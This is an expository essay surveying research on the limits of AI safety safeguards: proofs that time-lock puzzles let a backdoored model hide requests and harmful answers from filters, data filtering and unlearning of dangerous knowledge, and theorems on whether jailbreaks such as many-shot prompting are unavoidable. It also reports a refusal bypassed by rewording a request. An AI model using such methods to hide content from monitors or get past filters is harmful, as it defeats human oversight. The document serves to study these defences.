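The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, so a sender can use one to lock a message for a chosen amount of computing time. In a toy example, the solver starts from 2 and squares ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the work by replacing this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. With enormous primes in place of 7 and 11, nobody knows a shortcut that works without the factors, and extra processors don't help much because each squaring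 needs the previous result.

The theorem begins with any model *M*, which takes about *t* steps to produce a token, and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that there exist a modified model *M*′ and a way of disguising harmful prompts such that:

- given a disguised version of a harmful prompt, *M*′ answers almost exactly as *M* would answer the undisguised one;
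- given innocent prompts, *M*′ almost always behaves just like *M*;
- no filter that takes far fewer than *t*^*ε* steps can tell disguised prompts from innocent ones with more than a small advantage, where *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The filter's advantage is the difference between the share of disguised prompts it blocks and the share of innocent prompts it blocks. If the advantage is at most one percentage point, a filter that passes 99 per cent of innocent prompts must also pass at least 98 per cent of disguised ones.

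In the proof, a disguised prompt contains the harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which the model has time to open but the filter does not. The puzzle must also not stand out. Any program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices of wording. An unopened puzzle looks random, so it can replace those choices, and the resulting prompt reads like an innocent one.

All of this assumes that the puzzles are slow to solve. Nobody has proved this, though decades of experience support it. A large quantum computer could break the puzzle in the example by finding the factors, but cryptographers have since built time-lock puzzles on other problems that may resist quantum computers.

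### How far the theorem reaches

Ball and colleagues' theorem is narrower than Quanta Magazine's reading that there will always be a way through any filter. The proof relies on *M*′, a model nobody has deployed, which they construct to look for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, open it and follow the instructions inside. An honestly trained model would probably never look for the puzzle, and if it did find a hidden request, it could refuse. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state explicitly in *Lecture 18*, their notes on Gluch's April 2026 MIT lecture about the result, that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model is open to jailbreaks.

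Ball and colleagues concede that *M*′ may seem contrived, but they argue that it matters because an outside body that filters a model without seeing inside it needs a filter that works for every possible model, and the theorem shows that no fast filter does. They also note that weaknesses that look artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016 a thief stole over $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, using a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. Later demonstrations used much simpler methods than the theorem's to exploit the same gap between filter and model and get harmful requests past the filters of deployed systems.

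The theorem also doesn't specify how much weaker the filter has to be, only that some suitable *ε* exists. Suppose the model takes a trillion steps. If *ε* were 0.9, the theorem would cover filters that take well under 63 billion steps, about a sixteenth as many. If *ε* were 0.5, it would cover only filters that take well under a million steps, so a filter with a hundredth of the model's time would not be covered. These steps must also be sequential. A larger network mostly does more work in parallel, which helps little with a chain of squarings, so the gap that matters is probably less in the number of parameters than in how long each system works before it responds.

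### Filtering the answer

A filter that reads the model's answer has more information than one that reads only the prompt, but Ball and colleagues prove that it can also fail. For every model *M*, there exist a modified model *M*′ and a measure of harm such that the answers of *M*′ are harmful by that measure, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the harmless answers of *M*. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

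The proof again relies on a time-lock puzzle, this time in the answer. The library's assistant might return a paragraph about gardening that hides the murderer's name in such a puzzle. The filter has to judge the answer before it is sent, but the reader can spend a weekend solving the puzzle. Unlike the codes that Glukhov and colleagues consider, this method doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret.

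The measure of harm represents what happens when somebody acts on the answer, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. The theorem needs this separation because, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains, a measure of harm that a program could compute would itself be a filter. The theorem is therefore about answers whose danger is hard to recognise by reading them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for answers is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not cover an answer that names the murderer in plain English. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

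They also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. These rule out more filters and need weaker assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the table, "efficient" means, as usual in cryptography, that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key size.

| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | What the modified model does | Assumption |
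|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Opens puzzles in prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | All efficient ones | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | All efficient ones | Publishes a key and keeps its secret counterpart | Public-key encryption exists |
| Answers | All efficient ones | Puts puzzles in its answers | Time-lock puzzles exist |

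### Ways around the theorems

Refusing whatever the filter cannot read is a good defence against ordinary codes, but the theorem on prompts still applies. The disguised prompts are readable and look innocent, so a filter could block them only by blocking innocent prompts at nearly the same rate, which is an extreme form of over-refusal.

A filter could instead reword every prompt before passing it on, to scramble anything hidden in the wording. Ball and colleagues connect this defence to watermarks, hidden statistical marks that show which model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewording, so can a hidden request. No known watermark provably survives every edit, so a filter that reworded prompts thoroughly enough might still remove hidden requests. But it would also change what users wrote, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants comments on a poem or a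 contract.

Many developers filter both prompts and answers, which avoids much of the theorem's limit on prompt filters. Once *M*′ has solved the puzzle and replied, the danger may be plain in the reply. This requires checking every answer before the user receives it. The check will still fail if the model also disguises its reply, or if no one can recognise the harm without a lot of work.

The theorem on prompts does not apply to a filter that gets as much computing time as the model, since that filter can solve any puzzle the model can. The theorem on answers still applies, because it covers even filters that run for longer than the model. Each request could also cost about twice as much and take longer. Marinov and Fitzgerald record two further objections: a filter as capable as the model could simply replace it, and the filter itself would have to be made safe. The first objection is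 weak because equal computing time does not give the filter equal skill. A filter trained only to judge requests could not write a novel, however long it ran. The second is more serious, because an attacker may be able to write prompts that fool the filter directly.

More computing time helps a filter only if it improves the filter's judgement. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave several filters larger and larger budgets for examining a model's candidate answers. The rate of harmful answers fell at first, but for every model it levelled off above zero. They present this as evidence of a lasting floor. However, they used keywords to score harm, and several of their filters also relied on keywords. Extra time does not make keyword matching any better at interpreting a request, so the floor may reflect the study's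 method more than a general limit on filters.

These theorems about filters don't apply to a safeguard that reads the model's internal state, because they all assume the filter cannot see inside the model. *M*′ has to recover a hidden request before it can act on it, so the request must appear somewhere in its computation. Zhao and colleagues tested a safeguard of this kind, which reads a model's internal judgement of harm. Building one requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside regulators usually do not. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should get this access.

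Glukhov and colleagues set such methods aside in the 2024 version of their paper, *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*. They argue that internal signals are at best a proxy for whether a text is permissible, and that a safeguard that uses them can make mistakes and be defeated by attacks, like any other machine-learning method. The theorems don't apply to such a safeguard, but it again depends on a boundary learned from examples.

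## Must a useful model hold dangerous knowledge?

Suppose the library stops relying on refusals and instead trains its assistant on detective novels with the last chapters missing. A reader might still get past every safeguard, but the assistant could only guess whose name to sign on the killer's letter. According to the second premise of the argument, no useful model can be protected this way, because the knowledge that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. The theorem in *Mission Impossible* assumes this premise by taking the harmful text in the training data as given. But developers choose what goes into a model's training data, and experiments can measure how much less useful the model becomes when something is left out.

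### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text about dangerous pathogens. Their filter had two stages. The first selected documents containing at least two terms from a list, and the second used a small classifier to assess whether each selected document was hazardous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document selected in the first stage, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

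They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, even when the researchers used prompts designed to draw the knowledge out. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. However, the unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on the standard test, so the filter had a modest amount of knowledge to remove.

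Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly. When the researchers made the filter more aggressive, scores in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

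Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since an article about farming may contain two sentences about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each text, and the researchers replaced them with a placeholder before training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

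At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead gave a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects.

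A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford gave the same refusal training to an unfiltered model and to models whose training data had been filtered to remove medical content. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The researchers suspect that it only had to recognize that the words were unfamiliar. But when whole medical documents had been removed from the training data, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

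A filter for training data is also a learned boundary, so it misses some hazardous documents and flags some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. These mistakes do less damage than a safety classifier's, because an attacker can't target them. Someone who finds a request that a safety classifier misses gets an answer at once, whereas a document that the filter misses adds only a little to what the model learns in training. Missed documents still add up, and when Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

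Some developers already filter harmful text out of their pretraining data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open model that it had done this, especially for text on hazardous biosecurity topics. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could certainly filter their data but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do.

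### Unlearning, and what it leaves behind

Retraining a frontier model from scratch is very expensive, so researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which is called unlearning. One method, RMU, trains the model further so that hazardous text produces random internal activity while other text produces the same activity as before. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text away from its original direction. A third, MaxEnt, makes the model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible.

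These methods seem to work at first. In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous knowledge slightly better than filtering did. To find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, researchers fine-tune the model on the forbidden subject and measure how fast it improves. A model that still has the knowledge needs only a little fine-tuning, because it doesn't have to learn the subject from scratch. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran this test on MaxEnt in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, and three other groups ran similar tests on RMU or circuit breaking.

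| Study | Model size (parameters) | Unlearned model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Recovered after 13 million tokens | Recovered after 92 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Mostly recovered after 0.5 million tokens | Largely resisted the same training |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Recovered fastest | Needed 1.5 times as many tokens (documents removed) or 13 times as many (tokens removed) |
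| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Resisted less than a tenth as much training | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |

Filtering did better than unlearning in every study, though the factor of 1.5 shows that a coarse filter can leave a model with not much less dangerous knowledge than unlearning does.

The clearest evidence of hidden knowledge comes from fine-tuning on an unrelated subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which could hardly have taught them the biology in the test. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge, but the models with circuit breaking quickly regained theirs, so they must have had it all along.

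Unlearning is difficult because a network stores different subjects in overlapping sets of parameters. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) explains that information about any one training example is spread over many parameters, and that most parameters hold information about many examples. Removing one subject thoroughly therefore tends to damage others.

Fine-tuning differs from a jailbreak because it changes the model instead of giving it an input, and it usually requires a copy of the model's weights. But the fine-tuning results matter for jailbreaks too, because a prompt might also reach knowledge that is still in the network. Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which jailbreaks and reworded questions recovered supposedly unlearned information.

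### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives every user a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, and such a model is no use to a laboratory developing a vaccine. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and one without, but would have to pay for two training runs. A cheaper approach is to decide before training where in the network the knowledge will go, so that the developer can delete that part later.

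Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology in a model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters could change. When it trained on some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The model was then worse at biology than one trained on filtered data. It resisted fine-tuning as well as one trained with a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 5 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability.

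This approach is also less affected by labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to the removable part. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the rest of the network was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million tokens of it. Once part of the network specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part.

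Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can keep or delete each subject's modules, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. In a model of 800 million parameters, deleting a subject's modules removed knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering did, and the model's general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

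They then repeated the experiment at seven sizes up to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the deleted subjects. A big enough model with its virology module deleted could therefore do better at virology than a small model trained on it. If the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, even a filtered model could exceed that level if it were large enough.

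The models in these experiments were all far smaller than frontier models. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and they don't know whether later training the models to follow instructions would weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any of its products.

### Ways the knowledge can return

Training a model on the missing knowledge is often the cheapest way to restore it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The training material may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

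That obstacle disappears where the material is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, in the way a chatbot is trained on text, but left out all viral proteins. This clearly weakened the larger models on viral proteins and hardly affected them on others. But viral protein sequences are freely available, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost ability for under $80 even at the largest size. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

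Someone who can use a filtered model only through a company's website has to put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one of them. But no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

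If a reader pastes the last chapter of a novel into the library's chat window, the assistant can name the murderer, but the reader could also find the name in that chapter. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about models that can search the web, since anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool themselves. This is less reassuring when the useful facts are scattered over hundreds of technical papers that the attacker can't understand. A model that explains and combines those facts gives the attacker real help, even if it had never seen any of them before.

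In a LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still help once models can learn it from a prompt or work it out again. Someone replied that it would, because an attacker would have to supply large amounts of virology, and the company running the model could notice. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to reason at length about the subject, which gives a safety classifier much more text to analyze. Both arguments apply only when someone is monitoring the model, so they do not apply to models that people run on their own computers.

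A filtered model might also deduce dangerous knowledge it was never taught, because a body of science can leave clues about its missing parts. None of these studies tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33 per cent on another. When the unfiltered model received the same fine-tuning, it stayed well ahead. In another comparison, leaving out some virus families had little effect on how well the model handled the rest, so it had been transferring little from one family to another. At least in these fairly small models, related knowledge partly made up for the missing facts.

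### A skill that finds flaws and fixes them

All these methods assume that a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. In software security, the two can be the same. The clearest example is the work by Amazon researchers that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report on that work at Anthropic's request and without payment. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes her account. The researchers gave the model software with known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several manual steps.

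Moussouris thinks these were ordinary defensive requests and that the ability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". Defenders need a model to find a flaw, explain why it matters and test the repair. Willison agrees and adds that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

The knowledge needed to repair software is hard to separate from the knowledge needed to attack it. Suppose a program reserves space for 64 characters of a user's name but never checks the length. To repair the program, a model has to detect that a longer name will overflow the space. To test the repair, it writes a 65-character name and confirms that the program now rejects it. The same name triggers the flaw in any copy without the repair. Turning this into a serious attack may take much more work, but the model has already found the flaw and produced an input that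 triggers it.

A developer could filter descriptions of well-known security flaws and manuals for attackers out of the training data. That would remove some specialised knowledge, but a model that understands what code does can still find flaws in it. GRAM's cybersecurity module does not refute this. The module held what the model learned from research papers on security, while ordinary code remained in the general training data. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but nobody tested whether it became worse at finding flaws.

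Goertzel suggests controlling what the system releases. It could provide the repair and a test but withhold the steps for a working attack, and it could require proof that the user owns the code. This may limit the harm, but the model still has the skill to work out the attack. It also requires a judgement about which outputs or users are safe.

### How far the premise holds

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular facts found in a small share of all documents. A model that writes contracts, teaches history and repairs software can do without nearly all of them. As far as the experiments go, the premise that a useful model must hold dangerous knowledge therefore fails for many models. The premise is much stronger for a model meant for virologists because, as Roland and colleagues note, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make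 weapons. If that knowledge sits in a removable module, a developer can offer the full model to a few laboratories and a version without it to everyone else, but the module does not make the laboratories' version safe from jailbreaks. Goertzel sees less overlap between attack and defence in biology than in software, because engineering a pathogen and defending against one are different skills, and nobody can patch a pathogen after its release.

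The evidence is weaker for chemical and nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues reported a single score for all the weapons they studied, and Roland and colleagues showed only that a model can lose its ability to predict the text of nuclear physics papers. These subjects are also specialised, which gives some reason to expect a result like the one in biology. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

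The premise that a useful model must have dangerous knowledge is almost entirely true for software security if the model has to be good at programming, because removing its ability to find flaws would remove much of what programmers want from it. A model that only discusses novels doesn't need that ability, so even here the premise depends on what the model is useful for.

Some harmful outputs require no specialised knowledge. A model can write an abusive message using words and attitudes it could learn from ordinary fiction. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and that a few examples in a prompt could still bring out harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply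 with harmful requests. For these harms, as for software flaws, the developer of a general assistant still has to control how the model uses abilities it needs.

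## Does every behaviour a model can produce have a prompt that produces it?

Refusal training makes harmful answers rare, but it doesn't obviously make them impossible. Many people assume that if a model has any chance of saying something, however small, then some prompt must make it do so. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this, but only for models that behave like a mixture of different writers.

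### The model as a mixture

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. A well-behaved component writes nearly everything, and an ill-behaved component has a small weight *α*. In the library's assistant, the first might resemble a tactful librarian and the second a reader who loves spoiling endings. The probability of a text *s* is then

P(*s*) = *α*P₋(*s*) + (1 − *α*)P₊(*s*),

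where P₋ is the ill-behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one. The motivation is that many kinds of people wrote the training text, and the model has learned to imitate them all. A prompt works as evidence about which component is writing. If it reads like the work of a spoiler, the model will probably continue as a spoiler would.

The framework, called behaviour expectation bounds, assumes that every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. The theorem requires *α* to be above zero and the ill-behaved component's average score to stay at or below a negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable, which means that a sentence written by the ill-behaved component must, on average, provide more than *β* nats of evidence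 for that component, no matter how much text came before. A nat of evidence multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72.

Under these conditions, for any small number *ε*, some prompt of

(1/*β*)(ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*. To prove this, Wolf and colleagues draw the prompt from the ill-behaved component itself. The average evidence in *n* such sentences is more than *βn* nats, so at least one sequence of *n* sentences must contain that much. With enough sentences, the evidence outweighs any starting handicap, however small *α* is.

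### An example in log-odds

Each new piece of evidence can simply be added to the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Suppose the spoiler has a prior probability of one in a million, which gives log-odds of about −13.8. Suppose also that each sentence of the prompt adds 0.1 nats, meaning the spoiler is about 1.1 times as likely as the librarian to have written it. The odds are even after about 138 sentences, and another 46 raise the spoiler's probability to 99 per cent.

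If the prior is one in a trillion, the attack needs 276 sentences to reach even odds. This prior makes the behaviour a million times rarer but only doubles the length of the attack, which is why the theorem seems so damaging to refusal training.

A cap on prompt length changes the result considerably. A prompt of 100 sentences provides 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the spoiler's prior probability is one in a million, this prompt raises it to about 2 per cent, and an attacker who can keep trying will succeed after about 46 attempts on average. If the prior is one in a trillion, the same prompt raises it to only about two in a hundred million.

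Real sentences can be much stronger evidence than this. Nobody knows how to extract an ill-behaved component from a model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat on disagreeable statements as a substitute. When they gave text from the copy to the original model, the original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. For the Llama family, they estimated that such behaviours have priors between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, but that each sentence provides 5 to 20 nats of evidence.

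The experiment's outcome depended on the prompts' formatting as well as on how much disagreeable text they contained, and the dependence on formatting fits the theory less well. The markers that open and close a user's turn separated the statements in these prompts. When line breaks separated them instead, the chat model resisted, and Wolf and colleagues used it as their example of a well-behaved component.

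### Whether real models add up evidence this way

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a similar theory in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as, for instance, a narcissist or a psychopath, then asked it whether it would say various statements. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

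The probability that the model answered in character rose slowly at first, then sharply, then levelled off, as it should if evidence accumulates in log-odds. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the character moved the whole curve sideways, as a change of prior would. The researchers' formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

This is good support for the mixture model, but only for certain behaviours. Bigelow and colleagues chose characters they expected the model to adopt within 128 examples, and measured yes-or-no answers, so their results can't show that every behaviour has a prompt that produces it.

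They also found that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues show that their theorem can still hold in this case, as long as the evidence added by each new sentence shrinks slowly enough for the total to keep growing as a power of the prompt's length. The table shows how much the rate of decline matters. In each row, the first sentence provides 0.1 nats of evidence.

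| Evidence from sentence number *k* | Sentences to even odds from one in a million | From one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 138 | About 276 |
| 0.1/√*k* | About 4,900 | About 19,300 |
| 0.1/*k* | About 10^60 | About 10^120 |
| 0.1/*k*² | Never | Never |

In the last row, even an endless prompt would provide less than 0.2 nats in total. The theorem therefore requires the two components to stay different enough after thousands of sentences, which is harder to check than whether they differ at the start.

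Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked whether refusal training lowers the prior of a harmful behaviour or damages the model's knowledge of how to carry it out. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its chat training and found that only the prior had fallen. Examples in the prompt could bring the harmful behaviour back as efficiently as before, which is the situation the theorem describes.

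Arora and colleagues got a more mixed result from small models, which they trained from scratch on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned to favour one. A little fine-tuning mostly shifted the priors, but more also suppressed the models' knowledge of the other four sources. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. Training can therefore weaken a component as well as make it rarer, at least in toy models.

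A good fit also doesn't prove that a model contains fixed components. In the same experiments, ordinary power-law and logistic curves fitted the data about as well as the Bayesian formula, though the Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5 per cent, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best formula.

### A rare behaviour without a prompt

Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires a component that has a fixed weight in the mixture and stays ill-behaved for as long as the text continues. They summarise the result more broadly, as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability. That would include nearly everything, because the last step of a language model's calculation gives every possible token a probability above zero, although many products then discard the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible.

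Suppose the library's assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of mistakenly naming the murderer on each request, regardless of what came before. That probability is not zero, but no prompt can raise it, so a reader would have to ask about a million times on average to get the name.

The theorem doesn't apply to this assistant. A spoiler component would slip at nearly every turn, but the assistant has only a 10^−60 probability of slipping ten times in a row, so the spoiler's weight can't be much more than 10^−60. Longer runs of slips are even less likely, which lowers this limit towards zero.

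Nobody has built an assistant like this, and real models respond strongly to context. But the example shows that a model's ability to produce an output doesn't logically imply that some prompt will elicit it. That follows only if context affects whether the model refuses, and a developer can try to remove that dependence through training.

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee that a prompt can elicit knowledge the developer kept out of the training data.

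### When harmful answers outnumber safe ones

*Mission Impossible*, by Su, Kempe and Ullrich, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It splits a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to" or an elaborate role-play. The attacker may change only the query. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query affects only how probable each one is.

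The first theorem is about pretraining. It belongs to a family called PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the average gap between the two is no more than

√((KL + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of training prompts and KL measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Su and colleagues estimate that *n* is large enough to make this gap small. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, as the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real world's.

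Dividing the total error by the share of training prompts that are harmful gives a limit on the error for harmful prompts. If the total is 0.02 and a tenth of the prompts are harmful, the error on those is at most 0.2, so the model must imitate the harmful answers fairly well. If only one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. The limit is therefore no use when harmful text is rare, and filtering the training data makes it rarer.

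The second theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", applies to models after refusal training and assumes that this training makes harmful answers less likely without removing them. Su and colleagues explain why this is plausible for the usual training method, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting from its earlier version. In the model that best balances the two, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/*λ*), where *r* is the reward and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. If a refusal earns 2 points more than a harmful answer and *λ* is 0.1, the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of about 500 million but do not reach zero.

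The theorem then represents the model's response to a request as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. If the harmful answers together have a probability of at least *p*, the model counts as jailbroken. Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, of which 201 are harmful, and *p* is 10 per cent. Probabilities chosen at random would nearly always give the harmful answers a total of about 20 per cent. Almost every possible list therefore counts as jailbroken, and developers can't write enough safe answers to reverse this.

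Training doesn't choose at random, however, so the theorem includes a number *γ*ₛ, which measures how densely training packs models into the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with random choice. Even if the attacker changes nothing, the formula makes a jailbreak nearly certain in this example unless *γ*ₛ is around 10^25 or more. Values that large are possible because the list has 1,000 dimensions. If training confines models to a region a tenth as wide in every dimension, it packs them 10^1,000 times as densely. For a model that reliably refuses, the guaranteed minimum chance of a jailbreak can therefore fall below zero, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

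The theorem also assumes that an attacker can reword the query to move the probabilities some distance *ε* towards the harmful region. It doesn't prove that attackers can do this, and developers try to limit how far attackers can move them.

Su and colleagues used their analysis to improve refusal training. For harmful prompts, they changed the penalty so that it pulls the model towards its earlier answers to a safer version of the prompt. Compared with the same training without this change, the average success rate of attacks fell from 42 to 37 per cent on one benchmark and from 28 to 21 per cent on another. This helped, but the model was still easy to jailbreak.

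### The Waluigi effect

The mixture idea also has a popular informal version. Nardo (2023) argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

Nardo gives three reasons. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a forum that bans a topic has probably had users who discuss it. Once a character has been described in detail, describing its opposite takes very little extra information, since one only has to reverse the traits. Stories also tend to pair heroes with villains.

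Nardo also conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the villain in control. A villain can pretend to be polite, so a polite line is consistent with either character, but a single rude line permanently rules out the polite one. As evidence, Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which users saw turn hostile but never saw turn friendly again.

This reasoning has a weakness. Suppose the villain is rude in one line out of ten and the polite character never is. Each polite line is slight evidence against the villain, and fifty in a row cut the villain's odds nearly 200-fold. A villain who was always polite would not lose odds this way, but would also do no harm.

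When a fixed mixture writes both sides of a conversation, the villain's starting weight limits how often it can take over. If that weight is one in a million, about one conversation in a million ends that way. A user can raise the chance by writing text that favours the villain, but that is an attack rather than natural drift.

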